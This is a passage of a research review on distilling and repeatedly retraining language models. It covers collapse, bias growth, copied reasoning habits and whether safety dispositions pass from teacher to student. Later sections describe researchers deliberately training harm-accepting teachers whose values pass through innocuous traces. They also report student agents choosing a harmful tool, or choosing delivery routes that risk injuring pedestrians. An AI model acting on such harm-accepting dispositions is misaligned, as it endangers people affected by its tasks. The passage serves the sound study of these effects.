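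This loss of variety differs from a shift in disposition. Suppose a model checks its answer in 60 per cent of its traces, using many different phrases. If its successors still check in 60 per cent but always write "Let me check", they have lost variety and kept the disposition. If they check in 90 per cent, with wording as varied as before, the disposition has shifted. Both changes can also happen together, since a rare attitude can disappear in the same way as a rare phrase.

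In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) argue that collapse is itself a drift towards what models prefer. They had pairs of people, pairs of Llama 3 70B models, and mixed pairs learn an invented language and use it to pick out pictures. The models' languages ended up less varied than the people's, with more words that had several meanings. The mixed pairs' languages were closer to those of human pairs. The models learned from their prompts rather than through training, so the experiment shows a difference in preferences but doesn't test what repeated training does.

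### Ten generations of fine-tuning

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the theory by training models. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 50,000 passages of ordinary text. The resulting model wrote 50,000 new passages, which became the training data for the next generation, and so on for ten generations. They restarted training each time, and they repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B.

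They tracked compositionality, or how consistently the form of a sentence follows its meaning. For example, "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The bank sent a form to the customer" describe the same kind of event with the same grammatical structure. For many pairs of sentences, they measured the distance in meaning (who does what to whom) and the distance in grammatical form. The score is the rank correlation between these distances, so it is high when sentences with similar meanings have similar forms.

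The researchers expected the language to become more regular at first and then decay, as in the chains of people who had no need to communicate. They compared three ways of choosing the next generation's data: keeping everything, keeping a random 70 per cent, or keeping the best 70 per cent. To identify the best passages, they had a larger model score each one on whether it was consistent, could be used to answer questions and kept its meaning when summarised.

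| Generation | Compositionality, no filter | Compositionality, quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The score ended at 0.33 with the random filter, about the same as with no filter. The quality filter therefore helped because of which passages it removed, not because it removed 30 per cent of them. Guo and colleagues also started a chain from artificial text that was already completely regular, to test whether the early rise came only from the model tidying up messy human text. The score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, and then fell to 0.33.

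The two chains ended with nearly the same score, which may mean that both were heading for the base model's prior. This is uncertain because the unfiltered chain's score was still falling between generations 7 and 10, and the researchers didn't measure the prior separately.

English verbs are the clearest example of a growing bias. Without a filter, the proportion of regular forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87, and by the third generation the models were writing "wringed" for "wrung". With the quality filter, the proportion rose only to 0.71. The filter seems to have slowed the drift even though it wasn't designed to test verbs, whereas on a strict reading of the theory, the prior would determine any trait the filter doesn't test. Perhaps passages with odd verbs also tended to score worse on the qualities it did test.

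### Can a bias grow without collapse?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, measured political leaning across ten generations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Before any fine-tuning, a classifier rated 46.8 per cent of the model's articles as right-leaning and 47.9 per cent as centrist. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 American news articles, divided equally between left, right and centre, then trained each later generation on articles written by the previous one. The right-leaning share rose to 53.7 per cent after fine-tuning on the human articles and to 67.6 per cent by generation 6. The writing also became repetitive and incoherent, so model collapse accompanied the political shift.

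To separate bias from collapse, Wang and colleagues mixed original articles back into each generation's training data, at 10 per cent. This limited the collapse but also reduced the right-leaning share to 41.9 per cent. A second experiment, which began with centrist articles alone, was the only one in which a bias grew while the quality of the writing held up. The centrist share rose from 72.9 to 88.2 per cent even with real articles mixed in.

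The second experiment shows that a bias can grow without collapse, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 was returning to its own bias. The real articles were centrist too, and the theory predicts that adding outside data in every generation will change where a chain ends up. GPT-2 moved further from the 47.9 per cent it started with and closer to the data it was repeatedly trained on.

Wang and colleagues also looked for neurons whose weights changed along with the political shift or the decline in quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 were associated with the shift, 1,033 with the decline, and 389 with both. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap fits their view that the two problems have different mechanisms. However, a correlation can't show which neurons cause either problem.

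A more recent chain gives mixed results. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had Qwen2.5-0.5B write short professional biographies and trained it further on them, for five rounds. They tested whether it identified people's occupations less accurately for one gender than for the other. When the model completed the openings of real biographies, the score for this gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed. By the fifth round the gap score was 19.4, but the MMLU score had fallen from 42 to 32 per cent.

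When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5. By then its MMLU score was 25 per cent, no better than guessing, so its bias score means little. Proskurina and colleagues report that bias also grew when training was restarted, so inherited weights can't be the only cause.

Small models make these experiments affordable, but they may deteriorate sooner than larger ones, which makes it hard to tell whether a model's disposition has changed or the model has just deteriorated. Roe and colleagues, who tested larger models with traits they had added themselves, note that the main earlier evidence that a trait can grow along a chain of models came from GPT-2.

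Ren and colleagues found a bias towards longer answers that grew without making the model less useful. Llama-2-7B wrote several answers to each question, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and Llama trained on the best and worst with DPO. Over repeated rounds, its answers became longer and more helpful. When the researchers told the ranking model to prefer concise answers, the length grew more slowly and the answers stayed helpful, but when they pushed too hard for brevity, the answers became less helpful. The ranking model probably favoured longer answers, so the drift may not have come only from Llama.

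### Temperature can imitate a bias

Guo and colleagues do not determine when fine-tuning would approximate sampling. But even if each model reproduced the proportions in its training data, a chain might drift because of how the models choose their words.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random this choice is. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are, and near zero the model always picks the likeliest token. Suppose it would begin a check with "wait" 60 per cent of the time and with "so" 40 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of "wait" becomes

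0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.69

If the next model learns this proportion exactly and also samples at a temperature of 0.5, the share rises to 83 per cent, and then to 96 per cent in the model after that. At a temperature of 0.8, a common setting and the one Guo and colleagues mostly used, the share would reach 98 per cent after ten generations.

This drift can occur even if the learner has no bias. It strengthens whichever option was more common at the start, even if the base model would have preferred the other. Guo and colleagues treat a low temperature as a tighter bottleneck, and in their experiment it had a similar effect to a smaller sample. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moved the peak in compositionality from generation 4 to generation 2, and cutting the data to 5,000 passages moved it to generation 1 or 2. But a low temperature always pushes towards the majority, whereas the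 error from a smaller sample is random and can go either way.

Some of the growth in GPT-2's political leaning could have the same cause, since Wang and colleagues always had the model choose the most likely next token. In their statistical simulations, bias also grew without any sampling error, so a larger sample wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Temperature can't explain everything Guo and colleagues found, because compositionality still rose and fell at a temperature of 1. However, their models skipped the least likely tokens at each step, which would have removed some rare wording at any temperature.

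## Which reasoning styles and habits does the student copy?

Aneesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry reasoning traces from Kimi K3, and the student came to use backtracking phrases such as "wait" about as rarely as its teacher. It wrote 11.9 of these phrases per 1,000 tokens before training and 0.27 afterwards, compared with 0.23 in Kimi K3's traces. Its output also became much shorter, going from an average of 3,934 tokens per reaction to about 490 tokens of reasoning.

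The student then trained on its own correct traces, and after that with DPO on pairs of its correct and incorrect traces. The backtracking rate rose only to 0.32 after the first round and 0.33 after the second. The student showed little sign of returning to its old style, but this wasn't a hard test, because each round continued from the previous weights and the student's own traces were already in the new style.

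The student may have copied a style that came from the developers' prompt rather than from Kimi K3 itself. The prompt asked for a concise trace of 150 to 300 words under five set headings, from the type of reaction to a note on how a chemist would plan it backwards. Kimi K3 was also shown the correct product, so it had little reason to backtrack. Aneesh and colleagues say that either the prompt's instructions or access to the answer could explain the lack of backtracking, but they don't separate the two.

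The count is also crude. Its list of phrases mixes hedging with backtracking by including "could also be" and "might also be", and the researchers haven't checked the count against people's judgements. But the habit involved more than the word "wait", since the untrained model still scored 6.2 when they left that word out.

Training on traces can also make a student backtrack more. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. Before training, the model used none of the backtracking and checking phrases on their list when it answered a standard set of competition problems. After training, it used 42 per response, and its responses were almost six times as long. Students seem to copy other stock phrases too. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a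 student of DeepSeek R1 used logical connectives and human-sounding expressions about as often as R1 did.

### Tracing each sentence to its source

Liu and colleagues tested whether a distilled student falls back on its old habits when it gets new questions. They sorted the sentences it wrote by their probabilities, a method they call provenance tracing. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so a long sentence doesn't score lower just for being long.

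If T, S and D are the probabilities from the teacher, the original student and the distilled student, the researchers apply these rules in order:

| Group | Rule | Invented example (T, S, D) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | No two of the three differ by more than 0.1 | 0.82, 0.80, 0.85 |
| Teacher | T is higher than S by more than β | 0.60, 0.20, 0.55 |
| Student | S is higher than T by more than β | 0.25, 0.60, 0.50 |
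| Boosted | T and S are within β of each other, but D differs | 0.35, 0.30, 0.70 |

The limit of 0.1 comes from ten people's judgements of which differences were negligible. For each model and test, the researchers chose the value of β between 0.1 and 0.2 that best separated the groups.

Teacher and boosted sentences made up most of the output, so the students had not simply reverted to their earlier behaviour. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start of the output, where the models analysed the question and planned what to do. In one student, they also predominated after about 4,000 tokens, roughly as much text as its base model could handle. Liu and colleagues think the student had only the teacher's patterns to follow past this point.

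When gpt-oss-120b replaced DeepSeek R1, the actual teacher, in the analysis, teacher sentences became the least common group. This suggests that the method detects a particular teacher's influence, and not just the general style of reasoning models.

Checks of earlier work and changes of direction already appeared in the student group of sentences, and they were more common in boosted sentences. Training on R1's traces therefore seems to have strengthened a habit the students already had, while training on Kimi K3's traces nearly removed it from Qwen3-8B. Strengthening the habit didn't always help, since boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers in the two smaller students, while teacher sentences were more common in correct answers.

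In provenance tracing, a high share of teacher sentences shows that the student stays close to the teacher's style, but not that it learned each sentence separately. All three models score text that the distilled student wrote, so if the first few sentences sound like the teacher, the teacher will probably assign a high probability to the next one too.

### Attention to the same sentences

A student might also learn which parts of a trace to rely on. A language model's attention heads determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some repeatedly focus on the same few sentences. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, used these heads to score each sentence by how much attention it receives from sentences several steps later. The highest-scoring sentences, called thought anchors, often contain a plan or a doubt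 about earlier work, such as "Wait, I made a mistake".

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on traces from a 7-billion-parameter model that had itself learned from DeepSeek R1. The teacher and the student both read 128 of the teacher's traces. On mathematics problems, the correlation between their rankings of the sentences rose from 0.70 before training to 0.78 after. On general knowledge questions, it rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The overlap between their top five sentences also rose, and for mathematics the change was roughly equivalent to going from 2.5 shared sentences to 2.9.

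Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's anchors, but most of the agreement between the two models predated training. They probably agree largely because some sentences matter more to any reader. Training on any long reasoning traces might also have produced the increase in agreement, and comparing this student with one trained on an unrelated teacher's traces would help test that.

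Their deletion experiments are better evidence that these sentences matter for learning. They removed anchors from the traces, starting with those used for planning, checking or expressing uncertainty, and kept the final answers unchanged. Students trained on the edited traces learned less.

### Does structure matter more than content?

Li and colleagues altered their 4,618 traces in various ways to find out which parts a student needs. They trained a new student on each version and averaged its accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems.

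| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
| All with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| All backtracking and checking phrases removed | 63.0 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
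| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

They conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The clearest support comes from shuffling the steps, which removed the whole benefit of training even though it changed only their order. Replacing steps with ones from other problems is harder to interpret, because it both breaks the structure and fills the trace with irrelevant content.

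The claim about content is too strong. A student can tolerate many wrong digits, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when every digit was random. Li and colleagues also highlight results on a 2024 competition with only 30 problems, where a fall of 13.3 percentage points means four more wrong answers, so the averages in the table are more reliable.

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, added a reasoning style to traces that lacked it. They first studied about 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model and identified four kinds of turning point: noticing a mistake, checking a result, trying another approach and bringing ideas together. Over 96 per cent of the traces contained at least three of the four. They then prompted GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to solve problems in this style, with phrases such as "Let me double-check" and "What if" at each turning point.

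They trained three students on about 18,000 of these imitation traces and compared them with students trained on DeepSeek R1's traces. Both kinds of trace produced large gains, and the imitations matched R1's or came close. With either kind, an 8-billion-parameter student more than tripled its score on the 30-problem competition. Imitation traces that led to wrong answers also helped.

However, GPT-4o's traces contained sound mathematics as well as the added style, because the researchers had removed traces with wrong answers from the main set. A student trained on GPT-4o's ordinary solutions would show how much the style added, but the main comparison doesn't include one. Li and colleagues did train a student on ordinary short solutions to the same kind of problem, and it was less accurate than the original model. Those solutions came from a public dataset rather than GPT-4o, so this student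 is only a partial substitute for the missing one.

Lippmann and Yang added stock phrases to good effect, but their prompt for GPT-4o also asked it to explore, test and revise. Li and colleagues removed stock phrases with little harm. The two results are compatible if the student benefits from seeing reasoning change course for a reason, whether or not a word such as "wait" marks the change.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Shape of Thought* that even traces with similar structure can differ greatly in how well they teach, depending on how close they are to what the student would write. They trained small models on competition mathematics solutions written by either people or a larger model. Two of the students reached 23 per cent accuracy with the model's solutions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent with the human ones. Model-written solutions with wrong answers also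 taught better than correct human ones.

The students had a lower training loss on the model-written solutions from the start, which means they already assigned them a higher probability. Students also learned better from human solutions after a language model had paraphrased them. But correctness still mattered. On a number puzzle that the students could hardly solve before training, traces with wrong answers raised their accuracy to 16 to 21 per cent, and traces with correct answers raised it to 34 to 38 per cent.

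### Writing that suits the student

*The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports a similar effect. A small model learned less from a stronger model's polished solutions than from its own, although the polished solutions received higher quality scores. The paper suggests that their style was harder for the small model to learn, even where the logic was better.

Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, rewrote only the reasoning. A Qwen model, the generator, learned to fill in the reasoning removed from 10,000 Qwen3.8-Max conversations, given the question and the answer. A second model learned to tell real Qwen traces from generated ones, and the two trained against each other for five rounds. The generator then wrote new reasoning for 5,000 answers that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had given in coding tasks.

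Wang trained two students from Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the same questions and answers, one with Fable 5's reasoning and the other with the Qwen-style version. On the first of two Python programming tests, the Qwen-style student finished with 68.3 per cent and the Fable 5 student with 64.6 per cent. On the second, they finished with 59.5 and 52.4 per cent. The difference on the first test is six problems out of 164, and Wang trained each student only once. At an earlier checkpoint on that test, the Fable 5 student was ahead by ten points. The difference on the second test is more convincing because the Qwen-style student led at all five checkpoints.

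Wang suspects that a student learns more easily from its own model family's style, but acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate style from other differences. The generator also had the answer before it wrote, as Kimi K3 did in the chemistry study, which may have made its traces more direct. A familiar style isn't enough by itself, since a student trained on Qwen3.8-Max's own reasoning and answers scored only 47.0 and 24.6 per cent. Wang attributes the low scores to a weaker teacher and noticed that the student often got stuck in loops.

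Liu and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. For each question, they had several traces from the same teacher and chose the one with the most teacher sentences, to which the teacher assigned a much higher probability than the student did. With R1 as teacher, one student averaged 58.7 per cent on four mathematics tests, compared with 56.2 per cent when they chose traces at random and 55.1 per cent when they chose those closest to the student's own writing. Part of the gain came from length, since choosing the longest trace gave 57.9 per cent.

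These results are compatible if a student learns best from unfamiliar steps in familiar wording, but nobody has tested this directly. A test would need to vary the steps and the wording separately.

In iterated-learning terms, the student's prior affects how much data it needs to adopt a style. The experiments on familiar writing fit this, although they measure accuracy, not which style the student ends up with. The chemistry study measures style, and 40,000 traces were enough to override a habit that had appeared in every answer. So the student's prior can make some styles easier to learn without preserving its old ones, at least over a single round of training.

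The size of the student also matters. The larger Qwen3.8-27B was also trained on Kimi K3's concise traces. Before training, it finished its reasoning within the token limit in only 41 per cent of cases. Afterwards it answered within a few hundred tokens, and its accuracy rose from 26.3 to 79.0 per cent. Learning a long reasoning style can have the opposite effect on a small model. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small students of reasoning models that repeat themselves and keep reflecting until they run out of space without giving an answer.

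### Telling a copied habit from a copied surface

A student has learned to check its work if it checks when there is reason to and catches mistakes by doing so. Writing "wait" whether or not anything is wrong shows only that it has copied the wording.

Some of Li and colleagues' students had clearly learned only the surface features of reasoning. One student trained on shuffled traces opened over 92 per cent of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Another, trained on traces with two thirds of their steps deleted, used such phrases 45 times as often as the original model but was less accurate. The student trained without these phrases still gained most of the benefit of training, so it may have learned to change its approach without using them.

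In the chemistry study, a prompt could change the student's wording without changing its reasoning. When Aneesh and colleagues asked the distilled student to consider alternatives, its use of backtracking phrases rose from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens. But the share of traces in which it moved from one proposed molecule to another stayed at about 8 per cent, and its accuracy didn't measurably improve. When they told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not this was true, it abandoned 31 per cent of its correct answers and fixed only 6 per cent of its wrong ones. This student had seen few examples of real revision, so we would learn more by running the same tests on a student whose teacher backtracked often.

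A longer trace is useful only if the problem calls for it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares the number of tokens each of 14 models uses on a problem with the time people take to solve it. The teachers' token counts had a correlation of 0.64 with people's solving times, but the distilled students copied the length of the traces without this pattern. Li and colleagues' student did adjust to some extent, writing about 4,000 tokens per problem on the easiest of four mathematics tests and about 16,000 on the hardest. But a student could learn to write more on competition problems in general and still misjudge which ones are hard.

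Slightly changing the problem can also expose imitation. Yang, Huang and colleagues point out in *The Emperor's New Reasoning* that fine-tuned models often fail when the input changes, which has led researchers to ask whether the models learned to reason or only to produce the expected format.

An experimenter could also plant a mistake by giving the student two versions of an unfinished trace for the baker problem, one with the correct 45 − 27 = 18 and one with 22 in place of 18. A student that has learned to check its work should go back more often in the flawed version and correct the number. A student that copied only the wording would write "let me check" equally often in both, and might then confirm the wrong result. The experimenter should also run this test on the student before training, since it may already have had the habit.

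A teacher's mistakes may also be deliberate. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) includes a prompt that makes a teacher begin every solution with a wrong method, state a wrong answer, retract it and start again. These traces have the wording and structure of real backtracking, but the teacher plans the mistake. If a student trained on them also made false starts on easy problems, it would have copied the pattern without learning that backtracking is for correcting real mistakes.

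*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* compares the internal activations of Qwen models before and after distillation, and finds directions related to reasoning that only the distilled models have. Adding one as a steering vector can make a model think for longer or get to the point sooner. To show that such a direction carries a habit such as self-correction, an experimenter would need to steer the student on traces with planted mistakes and see whether it corrects more of them or only writes "wait" more often.

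## Do values and safety behaviour travel along with the skill?

Any reasoning trace can include backtracking, but a physics solution seldom involves a choice between a goal and someone's safety. Tang and Yen found that a student can still pick up its teacher's way of making that choice. The interpretation of their result depends partly on how they made the teachers.

### Making teachers that differ in one disposition

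Tang and Yen trained two copies of Qwen3-32B to complete 22 unfinished first-person sentences, one with harm-avoiding endings and the other with harm-accepting endings. One sentence was about a change that carries a 2 per cent chance of injury. In the harm-avoiding ending, the model holds the change back until the risk is gone, while in the harm-accepting ending it treats 2 per cent as low enough to go ahead.

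They used latent adversarial training, which is meant to make a disposition harder to remove. At each step, they searched for a small change to the model's internal activations that would push it towards the unwanted ending. They then trained the model to produce the wanted ending despite that change.

To check the result, Tang and Yen measured harm avoidance, the percentage of ManagerBench scenarios in which a model turns down an option that puts people at risk. The unaltered Qwen3-32B scored 50.6 per cent, the harm-accepting version 24.9 and the harm-avoiding version 56.3. Altering the model hardly changed its knowledge scores or its compliance with the harmful requests in two standard collections, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Tang and Yen made the same versions of a second model, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, which scored 36.8 per cent unaltered, 21.2 in the harm-accepting version and 48.0 in the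 harm-avoiding one.

The researchers also trained a control version on sentences about questions such as whether to record distances in metres or feet. An earlier pilot, in which they trained a model to agree or disagree with short statements, had shown that this control was needed. Statements unrelated to safety or personality increased harm acceptance by 59 to 68 per cent as much as statements about harmful traits did, so most of the apparent change in values came from the format. With the new sentences, the control version's harm avoidance was close to the unaltered model's.

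The control version didn't teach any students, but Tang and Yen also dropped the questions it failed. For Qwen3-32B, the selection left 6,943 of the original 16,364 questions.

### Six pairs of teacher and student

The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. For each of the two teacher models, Tang and Yen trained three copies of each student with the same training settings, one on the traces of each version.

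| Teacher model | Student | Before training | After harm-accepting teacher | After unaltered teacher | After harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
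| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

The scores are harm-avoidance percentages, and the gap is the difference in score between the students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers. The disposition passed from the Qwen3-32B teachers to all three students. It passed only weakly from the Mistral-Small teachers to two of the students and not at all to Granite, although the two Mistral-Small teachers differed by almost as much as the two Qwen3 ones. Tang and Yen don't know why less of the disposition passed from Mistral-Small.

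The gap depends partly on chance. Two repeats of the training, each with a different order of examples, gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite.

Some of the gap may also reflect general caution. In the control scenarios, where only property is at risk, the two Granite students that learned from Qwen3-32B differed by 11 percentage points in how often they chose the option that advanced the goal. The student trained by the harm-avoiding teacher chose it in 81.7 per cent of cases, down from 94.7 per cent before training.

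On harmful requests, by contrast, the students' compliance didn't follow any consistent order by teacher. Tang and Yen take this to mean that only the targeted disposition passes on reliably. But their teachers hardly differed in compliance, so the students had little difference to inherit.

They also gave the students tasks from PropensityBench, in which an agent's permitted tool keeps failing while a harmful one is available. In the scenarios where Granite used any tool, the harm-accepting teacher's student chose the harmful one 74.7 per cent of the time, and the harm-avoiding teacher's student 68.1 per cent. This difference is less secure than the ManagerBench result because the harm-avoiding teacher's student left more scenarios unfinished, and the benchmark scores those as safe. If all unfinished scenarios counted as failures, the two students would be nearly level on five of the six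 kinds of pressure in the test.

In the on-policy version of the experiment, where the teachers only scored what the students wrote, the gap was 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Granite. When the students trained on the teachers' traces, the gap averaged 23 and 20 points over three runs. The training settings also differed, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the absence of teacher-written text. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the on-policy gap came from the harm-accepting teacher. The harm-avoiding teacher's student scored only 0.3 points above the unaltered teacher's student.

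### What a reader would find in the traces

According to Tang and Yen, the traces contain no harmful requests or refusals. They ran two automated safety classifiers on the traces but don't report the results. Their best evidence is that none of the forty tokens on which each teacher most often differed from the other relates to harm or safety.

But several of the words that best distinguish the two teachers also occur in the 22 training sentences. "Spread", "round" and "how" appear in the harm-accepting endings, and "hold", "outcome" and "alone" in the harm-avoiding ones. Each teacher may have become more likely to use words from its own training sentences, even when explaining physics. A teacher that acquired its values another way might not have such distinctive vocabulary, so the experiment may overstate how easily values pass through technical traces in general.

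These words explain only part of the gap. When Tang and Yen computed the training loss without the positions where the teachers disagreed, the gap shrank by 59 per cent for Granite and 29 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving out the same number of other positions didn't shrink it by more than a point.

The disposition is easier to see in the students' written answers. In one scenario, a system that runs a delivery fleet can halve delivery times by using faster routes, with a 5 per cent risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed much the same advantages and risks but made different choices. The student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, arguing that the risk was low and that leading companies already accepted it. The student of the harm-avoiding teacher kept the slower routes, arguing that even a 5 per cent risk was a serious ethical concern.

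### Inheritance or erosion?

A student's values can change during distillation even if it learns nothing about values from the teacher. Developers usually give a chat model its safety training last, and further training on any subject can erode the effects of that safety training. Erosion differs from inheritance, in which the student changes in a particular direction because of which model wrote the traces. Both can make a student less safe, but a safer teacher would help against inheritance and might not reduce erosion.

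Comparing a student before and after training doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's disposition. Granite avoided harm in 24.1 per cent of cases before training and 28.1 per cent after learning from the harm-accepting Qwen3-32B, so by that comparison it became slightly safer. But students of the other two versions of the teacher avoided harm in 44.7 and 51.5 per cent of cases, and only a comparison with them shows how much the harm-accepting disposition held Granite back.

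The control that isolates inheritance is therefore a second teacher that differs from the first only in its disposition. If erosion were the only cause, the two teachers' students would change by the same amount. In five of Tang and Yen's six pairs, the students clearly changed by different amounts.

All three students trained on the unaltered Qwen3-32B's traces moved towards its score of 50.6 per cent, as we would expect if they were inheriting its normal level of caution. But Qwen2.5-7B fell from 35.3 to 26.6 per cent after training on traces from the unaltered Mistral-Small, which scored 36.8. Inheritance can't explain this drop, because it took the student further below its teacher.

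Compliance with harmful requests is the clearest sign of erosion. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 12.5 per cent of the HarmBench requests before training, and with 20.5 to 22 per cent after training on traces from Qwen3-32B, whichever version of the teacher wrote them. The teachers complied with about 5 per cent. Ministral and Granite didn't become more compliant after learning from the same teachers, so erosion depends on the student too. Another useful control would be to train each student on its own correct answers, since any change could then come only from the training.

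### What happened to published reasoning models

Most distilled models have no such control. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared published reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same size and family. The reasoning models were made by distillation from a stronger one, supervised fine-tuning on a small set of traces, or reinforcement learning.

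The distillation tests covered four students of DeepSeek R1. In the toxicity test, the models continued 1,200 offensive openings, and an automated classifier scored the results from 0 to 100. The distilled models averaged 20.28 with an ordinary system prompt, compared with 17.72 for the chat models. In the stereotyping test, the models were asked whether they agreed with statements such as "Rich people are smelly". A rater judged 10.50 per cent of the distilled models' responses to be stereotyped, compared with 4.91 per cent of the chat models'.

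These averages hide large differences between the models.

| Model family and size | Toxicity, chat model | Toxicity, distilled model | Stereotyping, chat model (%) | Stereotyping, distilled model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 11.9 | 23.3 | 16 | 39 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 32.6 | 15.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1 | 19.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 27.4 | 22.4 | 0 | 0 |
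| Average of the four | 20.0 | 20.3 | 4.5 | 10.5 |

The rise in stereotyping comes almost entirely from the smallest model. The small rise in toxicity nearly disappears when the published baseline of 17.72 is recalculated without a fifth chat model that has no distilled counterpart. Toxicity doubled in two of the model families and fell in the other two.

Toxicity scores also vary much less among the distilled models (15.7 to 23.3) than among the chat models (8.1 to 32.6). The same was true when the system prompt told the models to be offensive. We would expect this if the distilled models inherited the disposition of their shared teacher, R1. To confirm it, we would need to know whether R1 itself scores in that range, which Kini and colleagues didn't test.

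On other measures the distilled models changed a lot. They scored 20 per cent for safety on a set of harmful requests, compared with 80 per cent for the chat models. They declined to answer 8 per cent of questions about events after their training data ended, while the chat models declined 25 per cent.

The distilled models protected privacy better than the chat models in a test where the prompt contains several people's personal details and the model has to decide whether to reveal one of them. When the prompt also included three examples of such details being given out, the chat models revealed the information 97 per cent of the time and the distilled models 50 per cent. When the three examples were refusals, the figures were 22 and 5 per cent. The distilled models leaked less in both cases, so the difference wasn't simply a matter of how closely they followed the examples.

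DeepSeek's model cards list base models, two of them specialised for mathematics, as the starting points for these four models, rather than the chat models in the comparison. "Erosion" therefore doesn't describe the losses here either, because the students started without safety training. Their values would have to come from their base models and from R1's data, and comparing them with chat models doesn't separate the two influences.

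The s1.1 models, which make up the supervised fine-tuning group, are a better place to look for erosion because their developers started from Qwen chat models. They were trained on about 1,000 traces, also from R1. Their toxicity averaged 41.9, compared with 24.0 for the three chat models they came from. R1's larger group of students scored only half as high as the s1.1 models, so R1's own disposition is unlikely to be the main reason for the increase. The s1.1 models still scored 40.9 when the system prompt included an instruction not to write anything toxic.

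Some apparent changes in values may be failures to answer normally. The smallest s1.1 model was counted as refusing all of 1,000 simple questions about whether an action was wrong. With five worked examples in the prompt, it refused none. It had probably stopped following the answer format rather than started avoiding moral judgments.

The reinforcement learning group isn't fully separate from distillation, because its smallest model, DeepScaleR, started as the 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1. The two models score almost the same for toxicity (23.6 and 23.3), and their stereotyping rates are 43 and 39 per cent. Further training for mathematical skill seems to have left these dispositions roughly as they were after distillation.

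Kini and colleagues suggest measuring how far a model has drifted from its chat version. They calculated the KL divergence between the two models' responses to the test prompts and found that the models that drifted most tended to have the sharpest losses. On the toxicity prompts, the divergence was 474 for the smallest s1.1 model and 357 for the distilled model of the same size. This measure could warn a developer that something has changed, but it doesn't capture the direction of the change. To detect inheritance, a developer would also have to measure whether the student had moved closer to its teacher.

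### Passing on values deliberately

In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method that uses reasoning traces to teach safety behaviour. A reasoning model receives a user's request with the relevant part of a written safety policy, and works out in its trace how the policy applies. Another model with the policy scores the results, and the developers keep the best. They then remove the policy from the prompt and train the student on the request, the trace and the answer. Finally, they train the student with reinforcement learning, using a model that has the policy as the judge.

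Because the policy is missing from the prompt, the student can reproduce the trace only by learning the policy's contents and when to cite them. The values pass through visible content, since the model cites and applies the rules in its traces. Removing instructions from the prompt in the same way can also pass on something the developer doesn't want.

### Clean answers and suspect reasoning

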